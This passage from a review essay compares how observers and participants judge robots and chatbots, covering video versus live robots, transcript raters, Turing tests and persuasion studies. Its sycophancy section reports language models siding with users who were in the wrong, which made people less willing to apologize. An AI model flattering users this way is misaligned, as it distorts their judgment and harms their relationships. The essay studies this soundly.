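The best-known evidence against using screens comes from people's behavior rather than their ratings of the robot. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people moved books with a robot that was either in the room or on a live video link. People greeted and cooperated with the robot in both settings, but when it was in the room, they more often carried out an unusual request and kept a greater distance from it. They could interact with the robot in both settings, so a lack of interactivity can't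 explain the difference.

People kept farther from the real robot than from the one on the screen in the book-moving experiment, but did the opposite at the start of the gallery tour. Researchers also interpret distance in different ways. Plomin and colleagues took closeness as a sign of trust, but note that others have taken distance as a sign of respect. Responses to the unusual request are easier to interpret, because people either do what the robot asks or don't.

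*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were generally more persuasive, made a better impression and led to better performance when they were in the room than when people saw them on a screen. On a screen, people responded no differently to a real robot than to an animated character. Li concluded that the effect comes from the robot being in the room rather than from its having a physical body. But the survey compared the direction of effects rather than combining their sizes, so it can't show how much difference presence makes.

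Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot*, found only four experiments in Li's survey that compared impressions of a humanoid robot in person and on video. They also cite a 2019 review of 65 experiments, in which only six publications compared a live robot with video of the same robot. The results of those six were inconclusive, and in two experiments the robot on video did better.

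Mara and colleagues then ran their own test at a museum in Austria. An actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid, performed a conversation of about four and a half minutes about calendars and online shopping. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch it live, through a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen, and analyzed the answers of 119 of them. Participants only watched and never spoke to Roboy, so the study separates the effect of presence from that of interaction. The book-moving experiment also separated the two, but by having everyone take part.

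People rated how strongly they felt that they were in the middle of the scene and could reach out to the robot, Roboy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings averaged 4.88 live, 4.48 in virtual reality, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 on an ordinary screen. How eerie or likable people found the robot, and whether they would buy one, did not differ significantly between formats. The researchers suggest assuming for now that the format makes no substantial difference to such opinions. That is reasonable for large differences, but they designed the study to detect only medium or large ones, so it could have missed small ones.

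Presence may affect behavior more than it affects opinions. In an exercise study by Salomons and colleagues that Tsoi and colleagues cite, people made fewer mistakes with a robot coach in the room than with one on live video. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* describes an experiment in which 100 people solved puzzles, some with advice from a robot in the room and others from the same robot on video. As the title indicates, presence improved learning. A questionnaire about the tutor might have missed this, because people can like two tutors equally and learn more from one of them. The results on behavior and on opinions come from different experiments, though, so differences in the robots or the tasks could also explain the contrast.

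### Taking part or watching someone else

The comparisons so far changed different things between the two settings:

| Study | Robot's presence | Taking part or watching | Recorded in both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | Varied | Varied, but the robot hardly responded to anyone | Ratings |
| Hauser and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Ratings |
| Plomin and colleagues | Varied | Everyone took part | Ratings and behavior |
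| Bainbridge and colleagues | Varied | Everyone took part | Ratings and behavior |
| Mara and colleagues | Varied | Everyone watched | Ratings |

Tsoi and colleagues have the cleanest design because they varied separately whether people interacted with the robot or watched a recording, and whether the robot was real or simulated. They analyzed data from 160 people in four groups of 40. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and another steered an avatar through a simulation of the same room. Each person in the other two groups watched a recording of one of these real or simulated sessions from the participant's point of view. Viewers and participants judged the same encounters, so any disagreement between them can't be due to the robot behaving differently.

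Each session had two tasks. In one, people followed the robot around obstacles. Those who did this in the real room rated its competence at 4.65 out of 7, while those who watched the recordings rated it at 5.05. In the other, more varied task, the robot led people to four artworks, told them what to count in each picture, moved away and came back when they had finished. This time viewers gave lower ratings than participants, with averages of 5.20 and 5.56 across the real and simulated settings combined.

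As with hypothetical moral choices, the error didn't always go in the same direction. Perhaps people following a robot notice every time it hesitates, while people who need the next instruction value a robot that returns at the right moment, but the study didn't test this. The effects were small, and with four kinds of ratings and two tasks, one or two could be due to chance.

Watching had no significant effect on the other ratings. People who saw recordings of the real art task tended to find the robot less discomforting (1.71) than those who took part (2.06), but the difference fell just short of significance. The clearest difference in the other ratings was that people thought the simulated robot was better at understanding feelings and intentions than the real one, although both did the same tasks.

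The main weakness is that the groups were recruited differently. People who met the real robot responded to flyers or heard about the study from others, while everyone else came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. This difference could explain why viewers gave higher ratings in the following task. The paper reports no overall effect of watching in that task, which suggests that the two simulated groups, both from Prolific, differed little. However, an earlier study from the same laboratory, with another robot and only simulated encounters, also found that viewers rated the robot as more competent.

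Recruitment is less likely to explain the difference in the art task, because both groups came from Prolific. The published averages imply that people who took part in the simulation rated the robot about 5.5, while those who watched it rated the robot about 5.1. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that taking part can change a judgment even when both groups see the robot on a screen.

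Tsoi and colleagues recorded only ratings, and they suggest adding measures of behavior and bringing everyone into the laboratory. Such a study could also check whether each viewer's rating matched the one given by the person in the recording. The published results compare group averages, so they don't show how well watching predicts one person's reaction.

Woods and colleagues cite experiments in which babies interacted happily with their mothers over live video but became very distressed when they saw a recording. The mother was on a screen both times, but the recorded mother didn't respond to what the baby did. This is one reason Woods's team warned that the more a person and a robot interact in a trial, the less suitable video would be.

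### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The Hertfordshire study, the book-moving experiment and the 33 experiments in Li's survey used robots and screens that are now more than a decade old. The closest recent replication is *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people understand a wheeled robot's signals, such as that it is about to turn, has an error or is asking for attention. The robot gave each signal either with colored lights or through a small humanoid on top that gestured and usually spoke. Ninety-seven people saw the signals in online videos, and 139 saw them in person at the Deutsches Museum in Munich.

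The average share of correct interpretations fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum. Gestures and speech worked better than lights overall, and accuracy fell more for lights. The video results correctly showed which method was better but greatly overestimated how well people would understand the robot in the museum. A company that required at least half of interpretations to be correct would have approved these signals after the online test, even though they fell short of that standard in the museum.

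Something other than the robot's presence may have caused the drop. Online viewers could replay each clip, while museum visitors stood in groups of up to 30 and saw the robot from different angles. Schreiter and colleagues mention noise and distraction as likely causes. People who meet a robot in a public place face the same difficulties, so a company deploying one there would still need to know about the drop. But the drop doesn't contradict Li's conclusion that presence helps, because a video shown to the same crowd might have done even worse. It also doesn't involve interactivity, since the museum visitors only watched too.

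A smaller study suggests that video can hide the effects of changing a robot's behavior. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people judged a robot arm both in person and on video. In person, changing the timing of the arm's movements significantly affected impressions such as how humanlike or intelligent it seemed. On video, the effects were weaker and none was significant. With only ten people, though, a significant result in one setting and not the other is weak evidence that the settings differ, as Evans and Brandt pointed out about the mouse experiment.

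People may also trust a robot for different reasons in the two settings. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports interviews with people who had worked alongside robots in a real room or a virtual world. Those in the real room based their trust on sharing the space with the robots and observing them directly, while those in the virtual world based it on whether the robots' alerts were reliable. The two groups could therefore give the same average trust rating, but more reliable alerts might raise it more in the virtual world.

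Meta-analyses can detect subtle differences that small studies often miss. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combines 34 studies that compared robots in the same place as the participant with robots that were not. Schreiter and colleagues cite it as evidence that the differences can be subtle and depend on the context. Another meta-analysis, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants, or about 65 per study. A study that splits 65 people into two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Many reports of "no difference" between video and live robots are therefore weak evidence that the two are equivalent.

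### Encounters that would have gone differently

An encounter shown in a video might also go differently with a live person. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a robot that reaches for a stapler instead of a water bottle. In a video, the robot may correct itself and finish the task, and viewers may judge it by the recovery. Someone standing next to it might stop it as soon as it grabs the stapler, and so see only the mistake.

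Most of the live studies avoided this problem by keeping the robot's behavior the same. Hidden operators controlled the robot at the door and Roboy in the museum, and an operator with a handheld controller triggered the signals in Munich. This allows a fair comparison of people's reactions, but it doesn't show what the robot would have done without an operator. In the study by Tsoi and colleagues, the robot navigated by itself, but only in two planned tasks. None of these robots held a free conversation, so the comparisons give little guidance about newer robots that run on language models.

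Viewers may also not know what they are seeing in videos made for the public. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed such videos to 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Some of the robots acted autonomously, and people controlled others remotely. Without labels, viewers correctly judged whether a video contained remote control 52.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In 43.5 percent of cases, they overestimated the range of conditions in which the robot could do its task, for example by assuming that it would work outside a laboratory.

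For a random half of the participants, the videos included text disclosing any remote control or computer-generated images. The text raised accuracy about remote control by only 2.9 percentage points and reduced overestimation of where the robot could work by 1.6 points. Since the text disclosed the remote control, many viewers probably didn't read it or didn't understand the question. The low scores may therefore partly reflect inattention rather than how hard it is to recognize an autonomous robot.

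Nakajima also notes that developers may crop out the operator or publish only the successful attempts. Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly once in ten tries and its developer releases only that video. Viewers might accurately predict how impressed they would be to see a successful fold in person, but nine out of ten people who met the robot would see it fail.

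## Do readers of a chatbot conversation judge it as its participants did?

Participants and outside readers both see a text chatbot on a screen, so physical presence can't explain any difference in how they judge a conversation. The participant may have wanted something that isn't in the log or noticed things by steering the conversation, or the participant and reader may disagree just because people often do. The most useful evidence comes from studies in which both groups rated the same dialogues.

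### The same dialogues, rated twice

Svikhnushina and Pu used 1,920 dialogues between crowd workers and four early chatbots designed for empathetic conversation, covering 480 emotional situations, half positive and half negative. After each dialogue, the worker rated how polite, empathetic, likable, repetitive and sensible the chatbot was, and gave the dialogue an overall rating from 1 to 3. In October 2023, the researchers hired other workers to read the dialogues and answer the same questions, with three readers for each dialogue. They used the same hiring criteria as in the original experiment, which makes this a fairer comparison than several of those with robots. They also had GPT-4 rate the dialogues, following detailed instructions.

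| Correlation with participants' ratings | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single dialogues | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| System averages | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| System averages, by rank | 0.61 (not significant) | 0.83 |

Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outside ratings do not reflect the user's experience well. A developer who only wanted to know which chatbot was best could conclude the opposite from the 0.97 figure.

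Participants' ratings differed between positive and negative situations, and the size of that difference varied by chatbot. The readers' ratings showed neither effect.

### How averaging raises the correlation

Suppose that every rating is the sum of two parts. One is the quality of the chatbot, which participants and readers perceive alike. The other is noise, meaning everything else that affects a single rating, such as how that dialogue went, the rater's mood or a careless click. Let B be the variance in quality between systems and W the variance of the noise in one rating. If the participant's noise has nothing to do with the reader's, their ratings have only B in common, and the expected correlation across single dialogues is

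B / (B + W)

Averaging the ratings of n dialogues with the same system leaves B as it was but divides the variance of the noise by n. The expected correlation between the averages is then

B / (B + W/n)

With B = 1 and W = 2.1, the correlation is 1/3.1, or 0.32, for single dialogues and 1/1.00875, or 0.99, with n = 240. The correlation rises although no reader has understood any conversation better. In this model, as in the invented example of chatbots A, B and C, a reader's rating contains no information about a conversation except which chatbot was in it.

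The model assumes that both groups' ratings are equally noisy, that their noise is unrelated and that both groups value the same qualities in a chatbot. Published test statistics allow a rough check of the first two assumptions. They imply that the choice of chatbot accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in participants' ratings but only about 13 percent of the variation in readers'. Differences between chatbots alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.20 across dialogues (the square root of 0.32 × 0.13). The actual correlation was 0.32, so readers probably noticed some of the same things about individual dialogues as participants did.

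The assumption about shared values matters more in practice, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. If readers like long replies and users don't, readers will, on average, rate the wordier chatbot higher no matter how many dialogues they read.

The 0.97 also rests on very few data points. The significance levels fit a correlation across eight averages, apparently one for each chatbot in positive situations and one in negative situations, with 240 dialogues in each. With so few points, a single chatbot that is much better or worse than the rest can produce a very high correlation by itself. The readers' ratings clearly separated only one chatbot from the others. If readers and participants had agreed on the position of that chatbot's two averages, at the top or bottom of the list, and had ordered the other six in unrelated ways, the rank correlation would have been about 0.58, close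 to the observed 0.61. The study is therefore good evidence that readers can spot an outlier but weak evidence that they can rank chatbots of similar quality.

### How much readers agree with one another

The readers in Svikhnushina and Pu's study hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating.

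The low reliability of the readers' ratings limits how closely they could have matched participants' ratings. If a single reader's rating has a reliability of 0.11, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.27 and can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than about 0.52. The readers' correlation of 0.32 is well over half of that maximum. By the same reasoning, the average of a very large number of readers would have correlated with participants' ratings at about 0.6, almost exactly the same as GPT-4. GPT-4 may therefore have done better than the readers because its ratings were more consistent, rather than because it understood users better. Hiring more readers per dialogue would test this.

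*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adding readers improves the reliability of ratings. The researchers took 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and had about five readers rate each one on 18 qualities from the perspective of the person looking for a film. After adjusting for some readers being consistently stricter than others, they estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging five ratings raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41, as the formula B / (B + W/n) predicts. To reach 0.75, above which the researchers call reliability good, a study would need about 7 readers per conversation for satisfaction and about 22 for humanness.

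Müller and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the answers to specific questions. Readers' scores for satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system were so closely correlated that they seemed to measure one thing. A transcript study that reports how much readers "trust" a chatbot may therefore be measuring how much they liked the conversation. But both speakers in these conversations were human. The researchers also had no ratings from the original film seekers, so they could measure how far readers agreed with one another but not whether readers judged the conversations as the film seekers did.

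Agreement among readers also depends on what they are asked. For *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), 109 workers annotated 467 dialogues with recommendation chatbots. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.57 on their overall impression of a dialogue but 0.23 on whether the chatbot had aroused the user's interest. In *MEDAL* (2025), a test of chatbots in several languages, readers agreed in more than 95 percent of cases on whether replies were unsafe or factually wrong, and in more than 74 percent on whether they were repetitive.

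Raw agreement is high for anything rare, so the figure for unsafe replies is less reassuring than it looks. Two readers who each flagged 2 percent of replies at random would agree on 96 percent of them but would hardly ever flag the same reply.

### Coaching and translation

The people who talked to Svikhnushina and Pu's chatbots were acting out an assigned emotion, so they may not have had strong views about the replies. The conversations in *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) were closer to ordinary use. Thirty-one people talked to five health-coaching chatbots about topics such as sleep and fitness, choosing whichever of 33 scenarios best matched their interests. After each of the 155 conversations, the participant answered 19 questions about the chatbot. Three professional coaches and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then read all the transcripts and answered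 the same questions. The researchers averaged the coaches' answers.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly, and counted values above 0.4 as fair.

| Subject of the questions | Coaches and participants | AI rater and participants | Coaches and AI rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working relationship | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
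| Motivational interviewing | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Human readers mostly did better than the AI in this study, whereas GPT-4 did better than human readers in Svikhnushina and Pu's. This study used experts instead of crowd workers as readers, and a different AI model with different instructions. Its five chatbots also all ran on the same language model, so the differences between them were probably subtler than those among the four separately built chatbots in Svikhnushina and Pu's study. The two studies therefore don't show whether people or language models are generally better readers.

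The coaches agreed with participants least about motivational interviewing, a counseling style in which the coach helps clients find their own reasons to change, perhaps partly because of the coaches' professional training. In earlier interviews, coaches had recommended exploring a client's goals and motivation. But participants were less satisfied with chatbots that they thought had helped them explore their motivation, after adjustment for their other answers. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the chatbots that did this most were unpopular for another reason, namely that one of them kept asking questions. Even so, an expert who values good coaching technique might give a high rating to a conversation that the participant found tiresome.

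*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech translation, found no difference between how people rated translations of their own messages and how others rated them. English speakers recorded a short scripted message, such as a request to a pharmacist, and an AI system translated it into Portuguese. Some days later, the speakers rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it in real life. About a fifth had dropped out by then, so the researchers recruited replacements, who rated translations of messages that other people had recorded.

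After adjustment for translation quality and other factors, the average of the 1,358 ratings by original speakers differed from that of the 380 ratings by replacements by 0.009 points on a five-point scale. The published significance level implies a margin of error of about 0.11 points either way. The study therefore rules out all but a very small difference in the averages, unlike the robot studies that reported "no difference" after testing a few dozen people.

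The translation study doesn't show that a replacement would have agreed with the original speaker about a particular translation, because each translation's final rating came from only one of them. The coaching study compared ratings of the same conversation, which is a harder test.

The speakers also had almost no private knowledge. They couldn't read Portuguese, the message wasn't their own, and nobody replied to it. Before the final rating, both the original speakers and their replacements saw an assessment of the translation's quality and learned which questions a Portuguese reader had answered correctly. In effect, both groups were outside readers with the same information. By contrast, people who ask a coaching chatbot about sleep know things about their own lives that the transcript may leave out.

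If this explains the contrast, readers should match participants when the transcript contains the grounds for a judgment, and match them less closely as more of those grounds are known only to the participant. Attanasio and colleagues could test this by letting people send messages they care about and withholding the quality report. The ratings of speakers and replacements should then diverge.

### Names and typing indicators

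Readers can also respond to features that participants ignore. In 2024, Schuetzler, Grimshaw and Giboney explained in *Should Vignettes Be Used to Study Human-Chatbot Interaction?* that much chatbot research had relied on screenshots of conversations because even a simple chatbot used to take months to build. Language models had reduced this to hours, so the researchers proposed repeating well-known vignette studies with live chatbots.

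In *Vignettes or Bots*, Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a vignette or a live chat and varied cues that might make a chatbot seem human, such as a human name and a typing indicator (the moving dots that suggest someone is writing). These cues significantly increased how human the chatbot seemed in the vignettes but had no detectable effect in live chat.

As with the mouse experiment, this doesn't establish that the two effects differ, and the researchers describe their results as initial evidence. But Fu and Li's model of attribute weights would predict this pattern, because a short vignette contains little besides the name and the dots, while participants in a live chat also weigh everything the chatbot writes.

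If that explanation is right, vignette readers react differently more because they see so little of the conversation than because they don't take part in it. Researchers could test this by giving another group the full transcripts of the live chats, with the same name and dots. If the cues had no effect on those readers either, the shortness of the vignette would explain the difference, but if they still had an effect, taking part would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs this test, designers who choose a chatbot's name based on a vignette study may be adjusting something that users barely notice.

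### Telling people from machines

Whether a conversation partner is a person or a machine has a correct answer, unlike whether a chatbot is likable. In a Turing test, a questioner exchanges text messages with an unseen "witness" and tries to decide whether it is human. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from an earlier online Turing test, half of them with human witnesses, and had 109 students read 50 each. They call this a displaced Turing test.

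The live questioners had been right in 64.8 percent of these conversations. The readers were right in 48.6 percent, about what guessing would produce, and their verdicts matched those of the live questioners in 55 percent of cases, which is also close to chance. GPT-4, reading the same transcripts, was right in only 36.4 percent. The readers judged the most convincing GPT-4 witness to be human 78 percent of the time, whereas live questioners had done so about half the time. The readers judged the actual humans to be human 58.2 percent of the time.

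A reader can't follow up on a suspicious answer or see how long the witness took to reply. The students may also have made less effort, since they had 50 transcripts to read for course credit. They also came from a different population, since the original experiment recruited its questioners through social media. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the gap. But they point out that the readers were about as good as the questioners at recognizing humans and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and did worse only with the GPT models. A generally less able or less careful group should have done worse with all of them.

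Newer live tests show how much recruitment can matter. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each questioner talk to a person and a machine at the same time and pick the person. When the machine was a Llama model playing a shy young person who uses slang, students picked correctly in 54.6 percent of games and paid online participants in 35.3 percent. This 19-point difference between two groups of live questioners is larger than the 16-point gap between live questioners and readers in the displaced test. Students were the better group here, so the student readers in the displaced test weren't necessarily at a disadvantage. But volunteers who seek out a Turing test on social media may be keener than either group.

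The accuracy of live questioners also depends heavily on the machine and its instructions:

| Machine | Time limit | Live questioners who picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 5 minutes | 79% |
| GPT-5, playing a persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
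| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 97% |

The last row comes from *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), which let questioners take as long as they wanted. Only one of 37 mistook the machine for the person. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that machines succeeded in earlier tests because of time limits. But their own questioners took about 14 minutes on average, and machines did well in the 15-minute games, which lasted about as long. The instructions could also explain the difference, because Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, while Jones and Bergen told their most successful machines to use slang.

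Live questioners were right less than half the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona, so the 64.8 percent in the displaced test isn't a general measure of how well people do when they can ask their own questions.

AI readers have improved a great deal. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave language models 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and asked which conversation was with the human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9 percent, compared with 54.6 percent for the human questioners. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical traces of AI writing, reached 89.4 percent. Outside readers, at least when they are machines, can therefore detect evidence in the text that the participant missed.

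The AI readers' advantage may not carry over to ordinary chats. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8 percent to 59.0 percent when the machine it was judging played a persona. Hager and colleagues note that the AI readers are newer than the machines they judged and may have seen text by those machines in training. The readers also benefited from the participants' questions, because people in a Turing test try to expose a machine and most users don't. The study compared AI readers with live questioners, so it doesn't show whether human readers would still do worse than questioners with these newer transcripts.

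### Empathy as outsiders and recipients see it

Quartz describes two widely cited studies that found AI can sound more caring than professionals. In a 2023 study led by John Ayers, health care professionals compared physicians' replies to patients on Reddit with ChatGPT's replies. They preferred ChatGPT's 78.6 percent of the time, and rated 45.1 percent of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'. In a 2025 study in *PLOS Mental Health*, 830 people read answers to written scenarios about couple therapy. They couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT's answers from those of 13 therapists, and rated ChatGPT's higher for warmth and connection.

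Length may explain part of the first result, because ChatGPT's median reply was 211 words and the physicians' was 52. If readers take length as a sign of care, a larger panel would only measure their preference more precisely. A worried patient might share that preference, or might want one clear sentence about whether to go to the hospital.

The raters in both studies were bystanders with nothing to gain or lose from the advice. As Quartz suggests, this is a reason to doubt the findings, but it doesn't show that the people who needed help would have preferred the doctors or therapists. To find out, researchers would have to send real patients replies from both sources and ask the patients to rate them.

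Some researchers ask readers to judge a dialogue as if they were its user, as in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025). In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested how well readers can do this by first collecting the users' own judgments. Eleven people held 200 conversations with unnamed chatbots on personal topics such as money, friends and relationships. For every reply, they recorded how the chatbot had behaved and how they would have wanted it to behave. They also compared the reply with a version the chatbot had revised to suit them and with one they had written themselves.

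Eleven language models then read the conversations and predicted these answers. Given two versions of a reply, the best model picked the one the participant preferred 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Five of the models had a slight tendency to rank the versions in the opposite order from the participants. Three human readers did about equally well, scoring from 50.0 to 72.2 percent, but they covered only seven conversations.

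All eleven models were better at reporting how the chatbot had behaved than at predicting how the participant wanted it to behave, by 3 to 8 percentage points. This supports the idea that readers do best when the answer is in the transcript. When Lubrano and colleagues gave the models each participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation, most did no better overall. This suggests that readers lack more than background facts, but a psychological profile may be the wrong kind of background, since it doesn't reveal what someone hoped to hear in that conversation.

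The models were also worse at following the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.20 for these participants and 0.31 for the others. Only five of the eleven participants had a diagnosis, so the difference could come from one or two people who express their feelings unusually. If the difference holds in a larger group, AI graders will be least accurate about the distressed users whom many safety tests are meant to protect.

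## Do effects on people keep their size in live conversation?

Most of the studies that compared readers with participants had both groups rate a chatbot. Researchers also want to know how a chatbot changes the people who use it, such as whether flattery makes them less willing to apologize after an argument. To test this, they can ask people to imagine an argument and read a chatbot's reply, which is quick and safe, or have people chat with one about an argument of their own.

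### Sycophancy in imagined and real conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who behaved badly. The voters had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases on average.

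For two vignette studies, the researchers adapted four disputes in which GPT-4o had sided with the writer against the voters. Participants imagined being the writer and read either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed their actions, or a critical one, which agreed with the voters. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how much they themselves were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. In the first study, with 804 people, some replies had a warm, humanlike style and others a neutral, machinelike one. In the second, with 801 people, all the replies used the neutral style, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies.

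In the third study, 800 people recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not. The table shows ratings with sycophantic replies minus ratings with critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live chat |
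|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All 18 effects were statistically significant, and each had the same direction in the vignettes as in live chat. But the live effect on feeling in the right was only about 57 percent of the average effect in the two vignette studies, and the effect on willingness to repair was about 41 percent. These drops are too large to be due to chance. The live effects on trust and the wish to return were between two thirds and three quarters as large as in the vignettes, and those drops could be due to chance. A developer could have learned from the vignettes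 that flattery discourages apologies, but would have expected an effect more than twice as large as the one in live chat.

The ratings of repair measure only intentions. Cheng and colleagues also examined the letters that participants wrote to the other person, a measure closer to behavior. In the letters, 75 percent of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic ones.

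### Why the live effects were smaller

Chance or a small change in procedure may explain part of the apparent halving of sycophancy's effect in live conversation. The two vignette studies used some of the same replies, yet their estimates of the effect on people's belief that they were in the right differ by 0.52 points, the same as the difference between the second vignette study and the live chat.

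The conflicts were also different. Voters had judged the writers of the Reddit posts to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have behaved quite well. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with relatively low stakes, to limit distress and to leave people room to change their minds. The replies differed too, because everyone who read a given vignette and type of reply saw the same text, while the replies varied from one live conversation to the next. The live participants also knew the other person in the conflict and might have to see them again.

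The published differences and percentages imply the approximate average rating in each group, which helps to locate the change.

| Study | In the right, critical replies | In the right, sycophantic replies | Willing to repair, critical replies | Willing to repair, sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vignette study | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Second vignette study | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
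| Live chat | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

After sycophantic replies, people felt about equally right in all three studies. Sycophancy had a smaller effect on this feeling in live chat because people who received criticism there still felt more in the right than vignette readers who received it. After criticism, the two groups were similarly willing to repair the relationship. The effect on that willingness differed because sycophantic replies discouraged people less when the conflict was their own. Someone who has lived through an argument may resist being told they were wrong and still want to keep the friend. Live participants could also have felt more in the right after criticism because they really had behaved better than the people in the vignettes.

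Cheng and colleagues had no neutral replies to compare with, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so their studies can't show how much of each effect comes from flattery and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In this study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming the other person isn't the same as feeling in the right.

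A simple model shows why a smaller live effect doesn't mean that conversation weakens an AI's influence. Suppose a person's final judgment is a weighted average of their own view and the AI's:

final judgment = (1 − w) × own view + w × AI's view

If the sycophantic AI's view is 4 points above the critical AI's, the effect of sycophancy is 4w, where w is the weight people give the AI's view. Vignette readers know only a short description of the dispute, so they might give the AI a weight of 0.5, for an effect of 2 points. People with a conflict of their own know much more about it and might give a single written reply a weight of only 0.15. If a live conversation raised that weight to 0.25 because the AI could answer their objections, the effect would be 1 point. The live effect would then be half the vignette effect, even though conversation had made the AI more persuasive.

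Researchers could separate the influence of personal stake from that of conversation by randomly assigning people to an imagined conflict or one of their own, and to a single reply or an eight-turn chat. The personal stake would be the likely cause of the drop if the effect of sycophancy depended only on whether the conflict was their own. Conversation would be the likely cause if the effect was smaller in the chats for both kinds of conflict.

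### Persuasion in messages and conversations

Research on political persuasion comes closer to this design because researchers can change the format while keeping the topic the same. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

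In two of the experiments, some people talked to a model and others read a 200-word persuasive message it had written. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41 percent more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52 percent more). These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or slightly more. Testing only the messages would have underestimated the models' influence, whereas the vignettes about conflicts overestimated the effect of sycophancy.

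The conversations gave the models more time to present evidence, so the extra effect may not come from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and estimated that each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, a gain of 3 points would take about ten more claims than the static message contained. The average conversation across the experiments contained only 5.6 claims, though the most persuasive models made many more. The amount of information therefore probably explains some of the advantage, but comparing the conversation with a static message that has as many claims would test this better.

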